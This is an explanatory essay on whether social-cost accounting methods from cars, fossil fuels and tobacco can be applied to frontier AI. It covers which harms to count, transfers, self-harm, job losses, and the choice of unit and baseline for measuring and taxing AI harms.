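# Accounting for the diffuse and delayed harms of frontier AI

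## What full-social-cost accounting is and why AI is a hard case

Full-social-cost accounting adds up everything an activity costs society, including costs its producers and users don't pay. Economists and public-health researchers developed it for cars, fossil fuels and tobacco. The result is usually a dollar figure per unit, such as per mile, per tonne of carbon dioxide or per pack of cigarettes. Governments use these figures to set taxes, compare technologies and decide which damage to tackle first.

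It is an open question whether the method also works for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Some of the harm from these systems is obvious. Much of the rest, if it exists, is spread in tiny amounts across millions of people or takes years to appear.

### The basic terms

The social cost of an activity is everything society gives up because of it, no matter who bears the cost. The social cost of a drive to work includes the driver's petrol and time, as well as the wear on the road and the fumes that pedestrians breathe.

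An external cost is the part of an activity's social cost that falls, without compensation, on people who did not choose the activity. The social cost of a loud party includes the drinks, which the host pays for, and the neighbours' lost sleep, which is external.

Marginal cost is the extra cost of one more unit. It can differ greatly from the average cost. For example, a ninth guest at a table for eight requires a second table as well as another plate of food.

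A diffuse harm is spread so thinly across so many people that nobody can trace an individual case to its cause. Smoke from a town's wood stoves causes extra asthma attacks every winter, but no doctor can tell which attacks would have happened in clean air, or which chimney caused the others.

A delayed harm appears years after the exposure that caused it. For example, someone who stood beside loudspeakers at twenty may hear badly at fifty.

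### Why unpriced costs matter

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou explained why unpriced costs lead to too much of an activity. A business keeps expanding as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs the business. Suppose a factory can make one more batch of cloth for $9 and sell it for $10, but the smoke does $3 of damage to the neighbourhood. The owner gains $1 and makes the batch, while society ends up $2 worse off, and the same happens with every further batch like it. The harms of factory smoke that Pigou listed included damage to buildings and vegetables, and the expense of washing clothes and providing extra artificial light. His most obvious remedy was a tax. If the owner had to pay $3 a batch, the extra batch would lose $2, and the owner would not make it. Economists now call such a cost an externality, though *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*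 (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Pigou did not use the word.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a firm deciding how much AI to deploy when a security breach would also hurt outsiders. Let p be the probability of a breach, L the firm's loss and e × L the outsiders' loss. The expected damage to society is (1 + e) × p × L, but the firm weighs only p × L. If outsiders lose twice what the firm loses, the firm counts only a third of the expected damage. In the model, it therefore never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and it may deploy more. How much more depends on e, which the model takes as given.

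In a 2024 article in the Washington University Law Review, the legal scholar Noam Kolt made this case about the companies that build AI. His example is the code-generation tool, which sometimes produces code with bugs and security holes. The programmer gets a worse program, but the people who suffer most are those who later run it, who never used the tool and have little recourse against its maker. Kolt likens this harm to carbon emissions and lists three things that make it worse. The maker is hard to sue, because the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each victim loses little, so few have reason to organise a claim, even if the total loss is large. The total may also be more than any one company or insurer could pay.

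The market does little to correct this. Programmers often cannot judge how secure the code is, so they will not pay more for a safer tool, and a laboratory that slows down for safety risks losing ground to its rivals. Kolt concludes that AI developers bear only a fraction of the cost of the harms they may cause, and so spend too little on preventing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers some support on the legal side, describing it as uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility. Kolt's argument is about incentives, though, and does not establish how large the cost is. Someone has to estimate it to know whether the problem is serious, because a developer who escapes even nine-tenths of a trivial cost is not much of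 a problem.

### The five steps

Every such account, whatever its subject, takes five steps:

1. Choose which costs count.
2. Choose a unit (cost per what?) and a baseline, which is what would have happened without the activity.
3. Trace cause to effect, from the activity to people's exposure and from exposure to harm.
4. Value the effect in money.
5. Discount, which means marking down later costs by a yearly percentage to compare them with present ones, and add up.

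The wood stoves again serve as an example, here with invented numbers. The external cost comes from the smoke that neighbours breathe and excludes the firewood, which the owner pays for. The unit is one more stove, and the baseline is the electric heater the household would otherwise have bought. If each stove causes 0.01 extra hospital visits a year across the town, at $5,000 a visit, the external cost is $50 a year. Over a stove's fifteen-year life, at a discount rate of 3 per cent, that comes to about $600.

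The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on difficult choices. If the new stove replaces an older, dirtier one, the baseline changes and the cost to the neighbours becomes negative, meaning the stove now saves them money. Errors also multiply along the chain. An analyst who could be wrong by a factor of two about each of the exposure, its effect on health and the value of a hospital visit could be wrong by a factor of eight about the total.

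Each of the older cases supplied part of this method. The bookkeeping in the first step comes from work on cars. In a 1996 Access Magazine summary of his study of American motor vehicles, Mark Delucchi sorted costs by who bears them and whether they carry a price, and he included the "free" parking that shoppers pay for through the price of goods. Work on fossil fuels supplied the impact pathway and the social cost of carbon. The impact pathway, which researchers built in ExternE, a series of European projects launched in 1991, traces emissions through exposure and physical damage to a monetary cost. The social cost of carbon is a price for the future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Work on tobacco supplied the attributable fraction, the share of all cases of a disease that would not have occurred without the exposure. *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable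 Fraction of Disease* explains that Levin showed in 1953 how to compute this share using only how many people smoke and how much more likely smokers are to fall ill.

### Sorting the harms of AI

How well these tools fit an AI harm depends mostly on how traceable the harm is and how long it takes to appear.

| Harm | Can anyone trace a single case? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud loss | To a victim and a sum; less surely to AI | Days to months |
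| Power-station pollution | To the plant, but not from there to one person's illness | Days to decades |
| Lost entry-level jobs | Rarely | Months to years |
| Weaker skills | Hardly ever | Years |
| Erosion of trust | Hardly ever | Years |
| Rare catastrophe | Probably, once it has happened | Unknown |

Fraud is one of the easier AI harms to measure, but estimates of its losses still differ widely. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The bureau said this could be too low, iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate was about seven times as high, at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).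 But the federation's total for all online scams is also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that it adjusted the AI figure for unreported crime in general and did not measure AI fraud separately. Neither figure shows how much of the fraud would have happened without AI. Reported losses can also be incomplete. In its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the FBI warns that its figure for ransomware, software that locks a computer until the victim pays, normally leaves out lost business, time and wages.

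The source of pollution is easy to identify. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) links a hotspot of dirty air that crossed state lines to the turbines at a single site. Nobody downwind can prove that those turbines caused a particular illness, but an analyst can estimate how many extra illnesses there were. Researchers developed the impact pathway for this kind of diffuse harm.

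Job losses are harder to account for. A graduate who never gets an interview cannot know whether AI was the reason, and Faivre and Cen note that even in the statistics it is difficult to tell workers AI replaced from workers it made more productive. It is also unclear how much of the loss should be counted. Pigou held that when a better method undercuts the old producers, buyers gain from lower prices what those producers lose. Faivre and Cen agree that replacing labour is not in itself an externality, and focus on its side effects, such as lower payroll-tax revenue and a greater need for public support.

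*Cognitive Debt* (2026) offers a theory, but not a measurement, of why weaker skills are an external cost. In its economic model, people who hand their thinking to AI consider the effect on their own future, but not the effect on everyone who relied on them to catch AI's mistakes or train the next generation. A population that can check AI's output is a public good because it benefits people whether or not they help maintain it.

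Trust erodes in a similar way. Kolt notes that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many for the site to vet. The burden of checking fell on one organisation, which could see it. The same burden is harder to see when it is spread across everyone in a society who now has to check information more carefully.

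Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, ask why people overlook harms that build up through repeated use. One reason is that there is no single event to notice. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A user who grows isolated while talking to a chatbot may be isolated because of the chatbot, or may have turned to it out of isolation. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline. The paper says that none of this is evidence that the risk is absent. It also says that repeated use can benefit people, and that social media provides mechanisms to investigate in AI but does not prove that the same effects occur.

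A rare catastrophe poses the opposite problem. Investigators could probably trace it afterwards, but beforehand there are no cases to count. Analysts therefore have to use expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's damage multiplied by its probability. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $10 trillion is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year, and analysts cannot use past events to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

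Courts and insurers can handle much fraud case by case, without a social-cost account. Lost skills and lost trust give them no case to handle, so an estimate may be the only way to bring these harms into a decision, even though estimates are weakest for them.

### What is new about AI

A general-purpose model has many more uses than cars, coal or cigarettes. It drafts letters, writes software and gives medical advice, and the harm from an answer depends on what someone does with it. The harm from a thousand chatbot queries is therefore not constant, unlike the climate damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same whoever emits it. Companies also build many products on one model, so, as Kolt observes, even a small defect in the model can reappear in all of them.

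The product also changes every few months. In early July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released three versions of its model GPT-5.6, and later that month it cut the price of the cheapest by 80 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A ten-year study of a chatbot would end with findings about a model retired long before, whereas cigarettes stayed much the same over the decades that researchers followed smokers.

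The number of users is another difficulty. OpenAI alone passed one billion that July, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. A harm of one dollar a year to each of them would total a billion dollars a year, and hardly any of them would notice it. Such wide use also weakens the comparison that tobacco research relied on. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* defines the attributable fraction by comparing the cases in the whole population with those expected if nobody had been exposed. People who never use AI are becoming rarer and less typical, and they are still exposed to it because they read what it writes and work beside people who use it.

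### The dispute over rough numbers

Supporters of the method point out that someone will decide whether to release a model with or without an estimate of its harms. If nobody puts a figure on a harm, the decision-maker will probably count it as zero, which is itself an estimate. Diffuse and delayed harms would drop out first, because conventional risk analysis, Kolt writes, encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that are improbable or hard to quantify. The ExternE researchers added that other people can check and repeat a calculation, and that money allows comparison between kinds of damage that have no other common unit.

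Sceptics reply that the numbers would be invented. To price the erosion of trust, an analyst needs a measure of exposure, a rate at which exposure does damage and a value for that damage, and may have no solid evidence for any of them. The total would look as exact as the price of a tonne of carbon but rest on much weaker evidence. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, accept that corrective taxes work badly where the social cost is hard to estimate, and that a tax based on a poor proxy can penalise useful activity or miss harmful activity. A total of costs also leaves out the benefits. Delucchi thought the benefits of driving probably far exceeded the costs he had counted, and the same may be true of AI.

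Both sides can be right, depending on what the estimate is used for. Suppose an honest estimate puts some harm anywhere between $10 million and $1 billion a year. That range is precise enough for a developer deciding whether to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard that would remove the harm, but it is of little use to a tax authority that has to set a rate.

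## Which harms count as social costs

Analysts have to decide whether a harm belongs in the account before they can measure or price it. *The Annualized Social Cost of Motor-Vehicle Use in the US* (Delucchi, 1998) counts a resource as a cost of driving only if a change in the amount of driving would change how much of that resource society gives up. Resources here include health and quiet as well as materials and labour. Petrol counts because people who drive less burn less of it, but general spending on health and education does not, because governments would spend the same however much people drove.

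Some costs only just qualify as social costs. If Americans drove less, their government might eventually spend less on defending oil supplies in the Persian Gulf, but the link is slow and uncertain. Delucchi included this cost, estimating it at $0.8 billion to $8.5 billion a year.

Payments that use up no resources, which economists call transfers, don't count as social costs. When a driver pays fuel tax, the government gains what the driver loses, so society as a whole loses nothing. Delucchi therefore subtracted taxes from what drivers spend. He also subtracted what producers earn beyond their costs, such as the large profits on oil that is cheap to pump, though he admitted that his figures for these earnings were often little more than educated guesses.

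### Six categories of cost

Delucchi sorted the qualifying costs into six categories. The table gives his low and high totals for 1991, with an AI cost that could go in each category.

| Category | US motor vehicles, 1991 ($ billion) | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Personal costs without a price | 527–968, mostly travel time | Time a user spends checking a chatbot's answers |
| Goods and services with a price | 827–980, such as vehicles and fuel | The chips, electricity and labour behind a paid subscription |
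| Goods bundled into other prices | 76–279, mostly parking | An AI assistant that comes with office software |
| Public services | 123–243, mostly roads | Police work on AI-assisted fraud |
| External costs in money | 43–104, such as repairs after someone else's accident | Staff time that journals spend on floods of AI-written submissions |
| External costs without a price | 68–730, such as illness from dirty air | Illness from power-station emissions |
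| Total | 1,664–3,304 | |

The two external categories together make up 7 per cent of the low total and 25 per cent of the high one. Their estimates are also more uncertain. The high figure for goods with a price is less than a fifth above the low one, while the high figure for external costs without a price is almost eleven times the low one. Most of the disputed harms of AI would be external costs without a price.

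Delucchi also listed harms that he did not estimate, including people's fear of traffic and the way large roads divide communities, and he warned against assuming that the omitted harms are trivial. AI's erosion of trust would probably also go unestimated at first. His rule of counting both the cost of pollution-control equipment and the damage from the remaining pollution is easier to apply to AI. An account of AI should include both what developers spend on safeguards and the harm that the safeguards fail to stop.

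Several AI costs don't fit the categories well. Free chatbots resemble free parking, except that investors rather than customers pay for much of their use. In *AI's Tax on Society*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) doubts that AI would be viable in the market without investors' money and without pushing costs on to everyone else. The chips and electricity are a social cost whoever pays for them, but an analyst cannot estimate that cost from what users pay.

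The use of training data is even harder to classify. Solove counts the personal data and creative work that companies take from the internet among AI's costs. By Delucchi's test, though, copying a novel does not use it up, and a licence fee would be a transfer from the developer to the novelist. Society does lose something if novelists write less because their income has fallen, or if people suffer from losing control of their data. But that loss comes from building the model and does not grow with each query. Similarly, roads destroy wildlife habitat, but each extra mile of driving does not destroy more of it, so Delucchi listed such costs separately from the external costs of driving.

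Faivre and Cen discuss higher electricity bills near data centres as a cost that AI shifts on to residents. Part of the increase may be a social cost, because it pays for new power lines, which take steel and labour to build. Another part may be a transfer from residents to the owners of existing power stations, who earn extra profit.

Fraud is awkward to count as a social cost because it transfers money from the victim to the thief, yet few people would want to count the thief's gain as a benefit to society. Delucchi thought that the costs of drunk driving and vehicle crime belonged under illegal or immoral behaviour, outside the usual economic framework. Where he did estimate the cost of crime, he left out crimes that people would have committed even without cars. An estimate of the cost of AI fraud would likewise need to leave out fraud that people would have committed without AI.

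In Delucchi's scheme, a harm can count as an external cost whether or not its victims are themselves users. Drivers suffer most of the delay in a traffic jam, but each driver ignores the delay they cause the others, so that delay is an external cost. Job applicants who use AI to send out hundreds of applications harm one another in a similar way. Each slightly improves their own chances but makes it harder for employers to notice anyone else.

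### Harm that people do to themselves

A driver's risk of injury in a crash they cause belongs in Delucchi's first category. It is part of the social cost, but if drivers know the risk and accept it, they already have a reason to drive the right amount. If they overestimate their skill, as research he cited suggests most do, they drive more than they would if better informed. Economists have argued for decades about the same kind of harm from tobacco, where the harm to smokers themselves is much larger than the harm to others.

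Manning, Keeler and Newhouse (1989) asked whether cigarette taxes cover the costs that smokers impose on other people. They found that non-smokers subsidise smokers' medical care and group life insurance, while smokers subsidise non-smokers' pensions and nursing homes, because many smokers die before they can use them. On balance, cigarette taxes probably did cover smokers' costs to others, whereas alcohol taxes covered only about half of drinkers' costs to others. Their midrange estimate for 1986 was that smoking cost others 43 cents a pack, including 26 cents for medical care, and that early deaths saved 27 cents, leaving a net cost of 16 cents.

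That result depended on treating the family as a single decision-maker. If a man's smoke gave his wife lung cancer, her illness counted as a cost the couple had chosen. The net external cost was 33 cents a pack in 1995 prices, compared with an average tax of about 50 cents in 1993. Counting non-smokers' deaths from lung cancer would have added about 31 cents, enough to reverse the finding.

Frank Sloan and his colleagues counted the costs to a smoker's family separately from the costs to the smoker. They estimated that smoking would cost almost $40 a pack over the lifetime of a 24-year-old, according to Duke University's *Smoking's Real Cost Reaches $40 Per Pack Over Lifetime, Duke Study Concludes* (2004). Smokers bore $33 of this, their families $5.44 and the rest of society $1.44. Sloan separated out the family because divorce is common and spouses may never have agreed to the smoking.

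The $1.44 is a net figure, which one of the co-authors breaks down in The Incidental Economist's *The cost of smoking-IV (external costs)*. The costs per pack were $1.78 in life insurance payouts that smokers' premiums did not cover, $1.02 in lost tax on earnings, $0.76 in sick leave, $0.49 in medical care and $0.24 in lower productivity. Against that, early deaths saved $2.06 in pensions and Social Security (the American state pension), and smokers paid $0.76 in cigarette taxes. The tax would have had to rise to about $2.20 a pack to cover the cost to the rest of society, and to more than $7.60 to cover the cost to families as well.

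None of these calculations gives the government a reason to act on the $33. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) argued that the government should give it some weight. The usual reason for leaving it out is that smokers weigh the pleasure against the risk and choose to smoke. Gruber and Köszegi modelled a smoker who always means to smoke less next month. In deciding whether to smoke now, this person counts every later cost at only a fraction, β, of its size. When next month arrives, the smoker discounts later costs in the same way and again fails to cut down.

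Gruber and Köszegi first estimated that smokers die 6.1 years early on average, which at standard values for a life comes to $30.45 a pack, not counting illness. They then set β at 0.9, which means a smoker ignores a tenth of the future harm, or about $3.05 a pack. The best tax is somewhat lower, because smokers who know their own weakness already hold back a little to keep their future smoking down. The difference depends on how fast the habit fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. Across a range of assumptions, the tax came out between $0.33 and $2.89. Smokers in their data adjusted quickly to new prices, which ruled out the lowest values, so they put the minimum at roughly $1 a pack. That is about three times the external cost of 33 cents, and it would apply even if smoking hurt only the smoker.

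The economist Kip Viscusi took the opposite view in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, finding no evidence that smokers make poor decisions about their own risks. The Cato Institute's *New Cigarette Paternalism* adds that people aged 16 to 19 estimate the risk of lung cancer from smoking to be much higher than adults do.

But a person can know the risk exactly and still fail to quit. According to *The New Economics of Smoking*, eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit, and 54 per cent of serious attempts fail within a week. This is good evidence that many smokers are not doing what they want, but much weaker evidence for any particular tax. The estimated tax is almost proportional to the share of harm that smokers ignore, so a β of 0.95 would roughly halve it. Gruber and Köszegi also acknowledged that their data could not show whether smokers had this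 kind of preference.

### Early deaths as savings

Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic*, which was commissioned by the cigarette company Philip Morris and came to light in July 2001, is a notorious example of a wrongly drawn boundary. The consultants added up what smoking cost and earned the Czech state in 1999. The gains they counted included $30 million saved on health care, pensions and housing for the elderly because smokers died early (Koppel, *Philip Morris Report Attacked*, 2001). Together with cigarette taxes, these savings outweighed the costs, according to CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001).

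Eva Kralikova, a Czech doctor who helped people stop smoking, replied that by this logic the government should kill everyone on the day they retire. She also disputed the sums. In Radio Prague's *Controversial Philip Morris report*, she cited a 1999 World Bank publication, according to which smokers have higher lifetime health care costs than non-smokers, even though they die younger.

Even if the sums were right, they covered only the state's budget, not society as a whole. An unpaid pension is a transfer, because taxpayers keep what the pensioner would have received. The pensioner has also lost years of life, which the budget does not count. In the American figures, pension savings were $2.06 a pack, while the lost life was valued at $30.45 a pack. Cigarette taxes are not a gain to society either, because smokers paid them.

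Manning and Sloan subtracted the same kind of savings, which was reasonable for the narrower question of whether smokers cover their costs to others. Their answer did not show that smoking did little harm. Sloan's co-author wrote in The Incidental Economist that the savings do not imply that preventing deaths from smoking is unimportant.

It would be easy to repeat the Czech mistake with AI. Suppose a health service replaces some of its therapists with a chatbot and saves $10 million a year, but patients recover more slowly. The health service's accounts would show the savings but not the slower recoveries.

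### When a chatbot user's harm counts

Harm to a chatbot's user is always part of the social cost, because the user is a member of society. People disagree about when that harm gives others a reason to intervene, and the tobacco debate suggests that this depends on how the user came to accept the harm.

An accountant might let a chatbot write all her letters, knowing that her own writing will get worse. If she thinks the time saved is worth it, her lost skill is a private cost, like the time a driver spends on an empty road. The loss is real, but she has already weighed it against the benefit.

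If she has not noticed that her writing is getting worse, she is more like the driver who overestimates their skill. Delucchi's remedy for a personal cost was that the person should be fully aware of it. That may be hard here, because she may discover the loss only when the chatbot is unavailable or makes a mistake she can no longer spot.

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every night and wants to stop but keeps failing. He is closer to Gruber and Köszegi's smoker. If each month of this does $50 of later damage to his sleep, work and friendships, the social cost is $50. If he takes $45 of that into account when he opens the app, he ignores $5, and only that $5 justifies intervention on his behalf.

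Some of the damage may also fall on people who never chose it. Sloan's argument about spouses applies to the partner of a heavy user and to an employee whose company requires her to use AI. Because the company makes that decision, her loss of skill is an external cost unless her pay makes up for it, even though she is the user. Her lost skills can also hurt outsiders who relied on her to catch mistakes.

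Not all of this is clearly damage. Most useful tools weaken some skill, and few people regret forgetting how to do long division. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be lonely and better off for the company. Economists could make a case against smoking because they knew how many years of life smokers lost and how often people tried and failed to quit. For chatbots, they would need to know what share of users try to cut down and cannot, and how much better off those who succeed become. Without such figures, an analyst has little basis for choosing between a β of 0.9 and a β of 1, at which users ignore nothing.

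### Whether a lost job is a cost

Solove counts the lost livelihoods of workers replaced by AI among the costs that AI companies push onto others. Pigou argued against this kind of claim that buyers gain what displaced producers lose. An invented example, which assumes that pay matches the value of the work, shows what each gets right.

A translator earns $60,000 a year. Her employer replaces her with an AI system that uses $5,000 a year of chips, power and labour, so the employer and its customers gain $55,000 a year between them. If she immediately finds another job at $40,000, she is $20,000 a year worse off, but society is $35,000 a year better off, because it still gets the translations and also gets what she produces in her new job. Her loss is a transfer, since it is part of the $55,000 that others gain.

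If she spends a year out of work instead, society is $5,000 worse off that year. It has the same translations as before, but has spent $5,000 on the AI system and gets nothing from her time. That is $40,000 worse than if she had found a job at once. Unemployment benefit would move some of that loss to taxpayers without reducing it. Any distress would add to the loss, and any enjoyment of the free time would reduce it. If her skills also fade and she can earn only $35,000 when she returns, the missing $5,000 a year is a further real loss.

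Weaker demand is the most disputed part. Faivre and Cen cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that firms ignore the spending lost when they replace workers with AI. A firm that lays off 100 people saves all of their wages but loses only the few purchases those workers would have made from it. Other firms lose the rest, and may lay off workers too. If so, firms automate more than is good for them as a group. One objection is that customers who pay less and shareholders who earn more can spend the saved wages elsewhere. The loss is real only if they spend less of the money than the workers would have, and if people and equipment stand idle as a result.

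Delucchi left out the extra profit that American oil producers make when prices are high, because it is a transfer, but he counted the output that the economy loses while it adjusts to a sudden jump in the oil price, at $1.8 billion to $31.5 billion a year. An analyst could treat AI the same way, leaving out the wage cut and counting the idle time. Delucchi also counted higher payments to foreign oil producers as a cost, because his account covered only the United States. Likewise, a Brazilian account of AI would count Brazilian translators' lost wages as a cost if the gain went to a company in California.

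The argument for including wage cuts is about fairness. Delucchi set aside who wins and who loses because he was studying efficiency, though he accepted that it matters more in politics. A dollar probably means more to a translator who has lost a third of her income than to a shareholder, so moving it from her to the shareholder can reduce welfare even when no money is lost. But adding her wage cut to the social cost would count her loss without her customers' gain. It is better to report transfers on a separate line that shows who pays and who receives.

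### Gross and net accounts

A gross account lists only costs, while a net account weighs them against benefits. Delucchi thought driving was worth far more than it costs, but he produced a gross account because, as he explained in Access Magazine, he knew of no credible way to estimate all the benefits. Analysts can value a small change in driving from how people respond when petrol becomes slightly more expensive. To value all driving, they would need to know what people would pay for the trips they would give up last, such as a farmer's drive to market when there is no other way to get the crops there. Nobody knows how much those trips are worth, though they must be extremely valuable.

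His own figures indirectly support his view. Motorists and businesses that run vehicles bear most of the costs in the first two categories, which make up between 59 and 81 per cent of the total. People who keep paying for cars and giving up their time presumably think driving is worth at least that much.

This reasoning is weaker for AI, because many users pay nothing. Using a free chatbot shows only that it is worth the user's time. Economists can instead ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American users in 2024. Use has grown a lot since then, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

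An estimate of AI's benefits based on how much money people would want to give it up can be out of date, too high or too low. A heavy smoker would want a lot of money to give up cigarettes, and the estimate would similarly count dependence on a chatbot as a benefit. It would also include the $100 a student might want to stop using AI while her classmates carry on, even if she would want nothing if they stopped too. The estimate can be too low because it leaves out people who gain from other people's use of AI, such as patients who receive a better treatment.

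Deciding whether to have AI at all would require weighing all its benefits against all its harms, but someone deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know only how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost and how much useful activity it would block. For example, a catalytic converter can be worth fitting even to a car that does far more good than harm.

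## The unit and the baseline

Delucchi added up the cost of all American driving. Governments usually make smaller decisions, such as whether to raise the fuel tax by ten cents or charge for a road at rush hour. These choices change the amount of driving only a little, so governments need the marginal cost. Delucchi warned readers not to use the average cost in its place.

*Automobile Externalities and Policies* (Parry, Walls and Harrington, 2006) reviews estimates of what American drivers cost other people. One possible cost is military spending to protect the oil that motorists use, which averages 0.5 to 6 cents per gallon of petrol. Some analysts believe that a small fall in petrol use would not change this spending, in which case the marginal cost is zero.

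On a congested road, the marginal travel time, meaning the total time one more car adds, is higher than the average. Suppose 1,000 cars are on a road, each trip takes 20 minutes, and one more car would slow each of the others by a second. The extra driver spends about 20 minutes on the road, and the other drivers lose about 17 minutes in total. The marginal travel time is about 37 minutes, almost twice the average.

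Which costs are marginal depends on the decision. The electricity used to train a model is a fixed cost once training ends, and asking the model one more question does not add to it. But someone deciding whether to train the next model should count all the electricity that training it would use.

### Why one fuel tax does not fit

Parry and colleagues summarised their best estimates of the marginal external costs of driving, assuming that a car travels 21 miles on a gallon.

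| External cost | Cents per gallon | Cents per mile | What it mainly varies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage | 6 | 0.3 | Fuel burned |
| Oil dependence | 12 | 0.6 | Fuel burned |
| Local pollution | 42 | 2.0 | Miles driven, and how many people live nearby |
| Congestion | 105 | 5.0 | Miles driven on busy roads at busy times |
| Accidents | 63 | 3.0 | Miles driven, and the driver, vehicle and region |

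They offered these figures very tentatively. Nicholas Stern's much higher estimate of the damage would raise the climate figure to about 72 cents. The table also leaves out the constraints that oil places on foreign policy, which they could not quantify.

A fuel tax suits the first two costs because they rise with every gallon burned, but they come to only 18 cents per gallon, while the other three come to $2.10. A tax equal to the total, $2.28, would be too high because drivers can save fuel without driving less. Parry and colleagues assumed that only 40 per cent of the fuel saved would come from driving fewer miles and the rest from more efficient cars, which cause just as much congestion. Each gallon saved therefore avoids the full 18 cents but only 40 per cent of the $2.10, or 84 cents, for a total of $1.02. More efficient cars also go further on each gallon, which raises the best tax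 to $1.11. American fuel taxes averaged 40 cents at the time.

Even that tax charges every driver of an average car about 5 cents a mile, which is too much for a farmer on an empty road and too little for a commuter at rush hour. Commuters also respond less to fuel prices than other drivers do, so the tax mostly removes trips that were not causing congestion. A toll that varies by road and time of day would work better. Fuel-economy standards, unlike a toll, make each mile cheaper, so people drive slightly more, and the added congestion and accidents can outweigh the benefit of the fuel saved.

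The right unit can also change. Once the pollution controls on older cars wore out, cars that burned more fuel caused more local pollution. Modern controls last much longer and have to meet a limit per mile, so local pollution now depends mainly on miles driven.

### Candidate units for AI

Each obvious unit for AI suits only some harms. The smallest is the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

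| Unit | Harms it tracks | Harms it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Pollution from running the model | Pollution from training, and any harm that depends on what the text is for |
| Query | Bad advice, and time spent checking answers | Differences in stakes, and long tasks that an AI agent does after one request |
| User-month | Dependence and fading skills | Harm to people who don't use AI |
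| Unit of computing, such as an hour on a chip | Resources used in both training and running models | How clean the electricity is, and what the model does |
| Kilowatt-hour | Power-station pollution and some strain on the grid | Nearly everything that happens after the user reads the answer |
| Model release | Dangerous abilities that nobody can recall once a model is public | How many people use the model, and how much |

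Tokens are easy to count, but they are not all alike. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) borrows the idea of a functional unit from environmental accounting. It counts a token only if the model produces it at a set quality and speed. Otherwise a small model could look clean because each token uses little power, even if users had to ask three times to get a good answer. This makes the token a better unit for measuring pollution, but it doesn't help measure fraud, because a convincing scam email and a thank-you letter can be equally long, equally well written and produced at the same speed.

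A tiny figure for damage per token can also hide a large total, or make a modest total hard to picture. *BIRDS* (2026) estimated that running language models at 100 trillion tokens a day causes about 0.85 species-years of damage to wildlife over a year, where one species-year is the loss of one species for one year. The paper equates this with 94,378 passenger round trips between New York and London, or about 260 passengers a day, enough to fill one large aircraft. The token count covers only part of the industry, so the true figure is higher. Still, the comparison conveys the scale better than a per-token figure with sixteen zeros after the decimal point.

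Faivre and Cen compare three of these units as things to tax. A tax on tokens, or on paid access to a model, would miss most training and might encourage firms to build their own models. A tax on purchases of computing power would cover training too, but companies with their own data centres could escape it unless it also covered internal use. A tax on data centres' electricity and water would cover both training and use, wherever the company gets its computing. Utilities already meter electricity and water, and Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use.

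A gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, so a single rate would be wrong almost everywhere. Electricity use also understates the burden on the grid, because utilities have to prepare for all the power a data centre reserves, even if it uses less. A charge per kilowatt-hour encourages data centres to use less electricity, while a charge on reserved capacity encourages them to use it more steadily. Faivre and Cen conclude that several taxes may be needed, much as drivers might pay both a fuel tax and a toll.

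Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, also compare taxes on tokens and computing, but as ways to raise revenue. As long as people consume most of what the economy produces, they favour a tax on tokens that consumers buy, which works like a sales tax. They would exempt businesses, because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient. A tax on computing hardware discourages investment, so they would mostly save it for a future in which autonomous AI systems absorb much of the economy's output.

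*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) recommends the same token tax to penalise wasteful use, but Korinek and Lockwood explicitly set aside the use of taxes to correct external costs. The difference in purpose matters because their tax exempts businesses, so a company that used AI to write a million misleading advertisements would pay nothing.

The model release is the natural unit for a developer deciding whether to publish a model. It also suits harms that nobody can reverse. Faivre and Cen argue that when simply making something available does the damage, as with a powerful model released without safeguards, a charge should apply upstream and not to each use. But releases are hard to count. OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.6 could count as one release or three, and a developer facing a charge per release would have a reason to call its next model an update.

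An account can use more than one unit. It can estimate pollution per kilowatt-hour and dependence per user-month, then add up both for a given release. Parry and colleagues did something similar when they used 21 miles per gallon to convert between costs per mile and costs per gallon. The conversion is much less reliable for AI. Most cars travel between perhaps 10 and 50 miles on a gallon, but one user may use a few thousand tokens a month while another, with a team of coding agents, may use billions.

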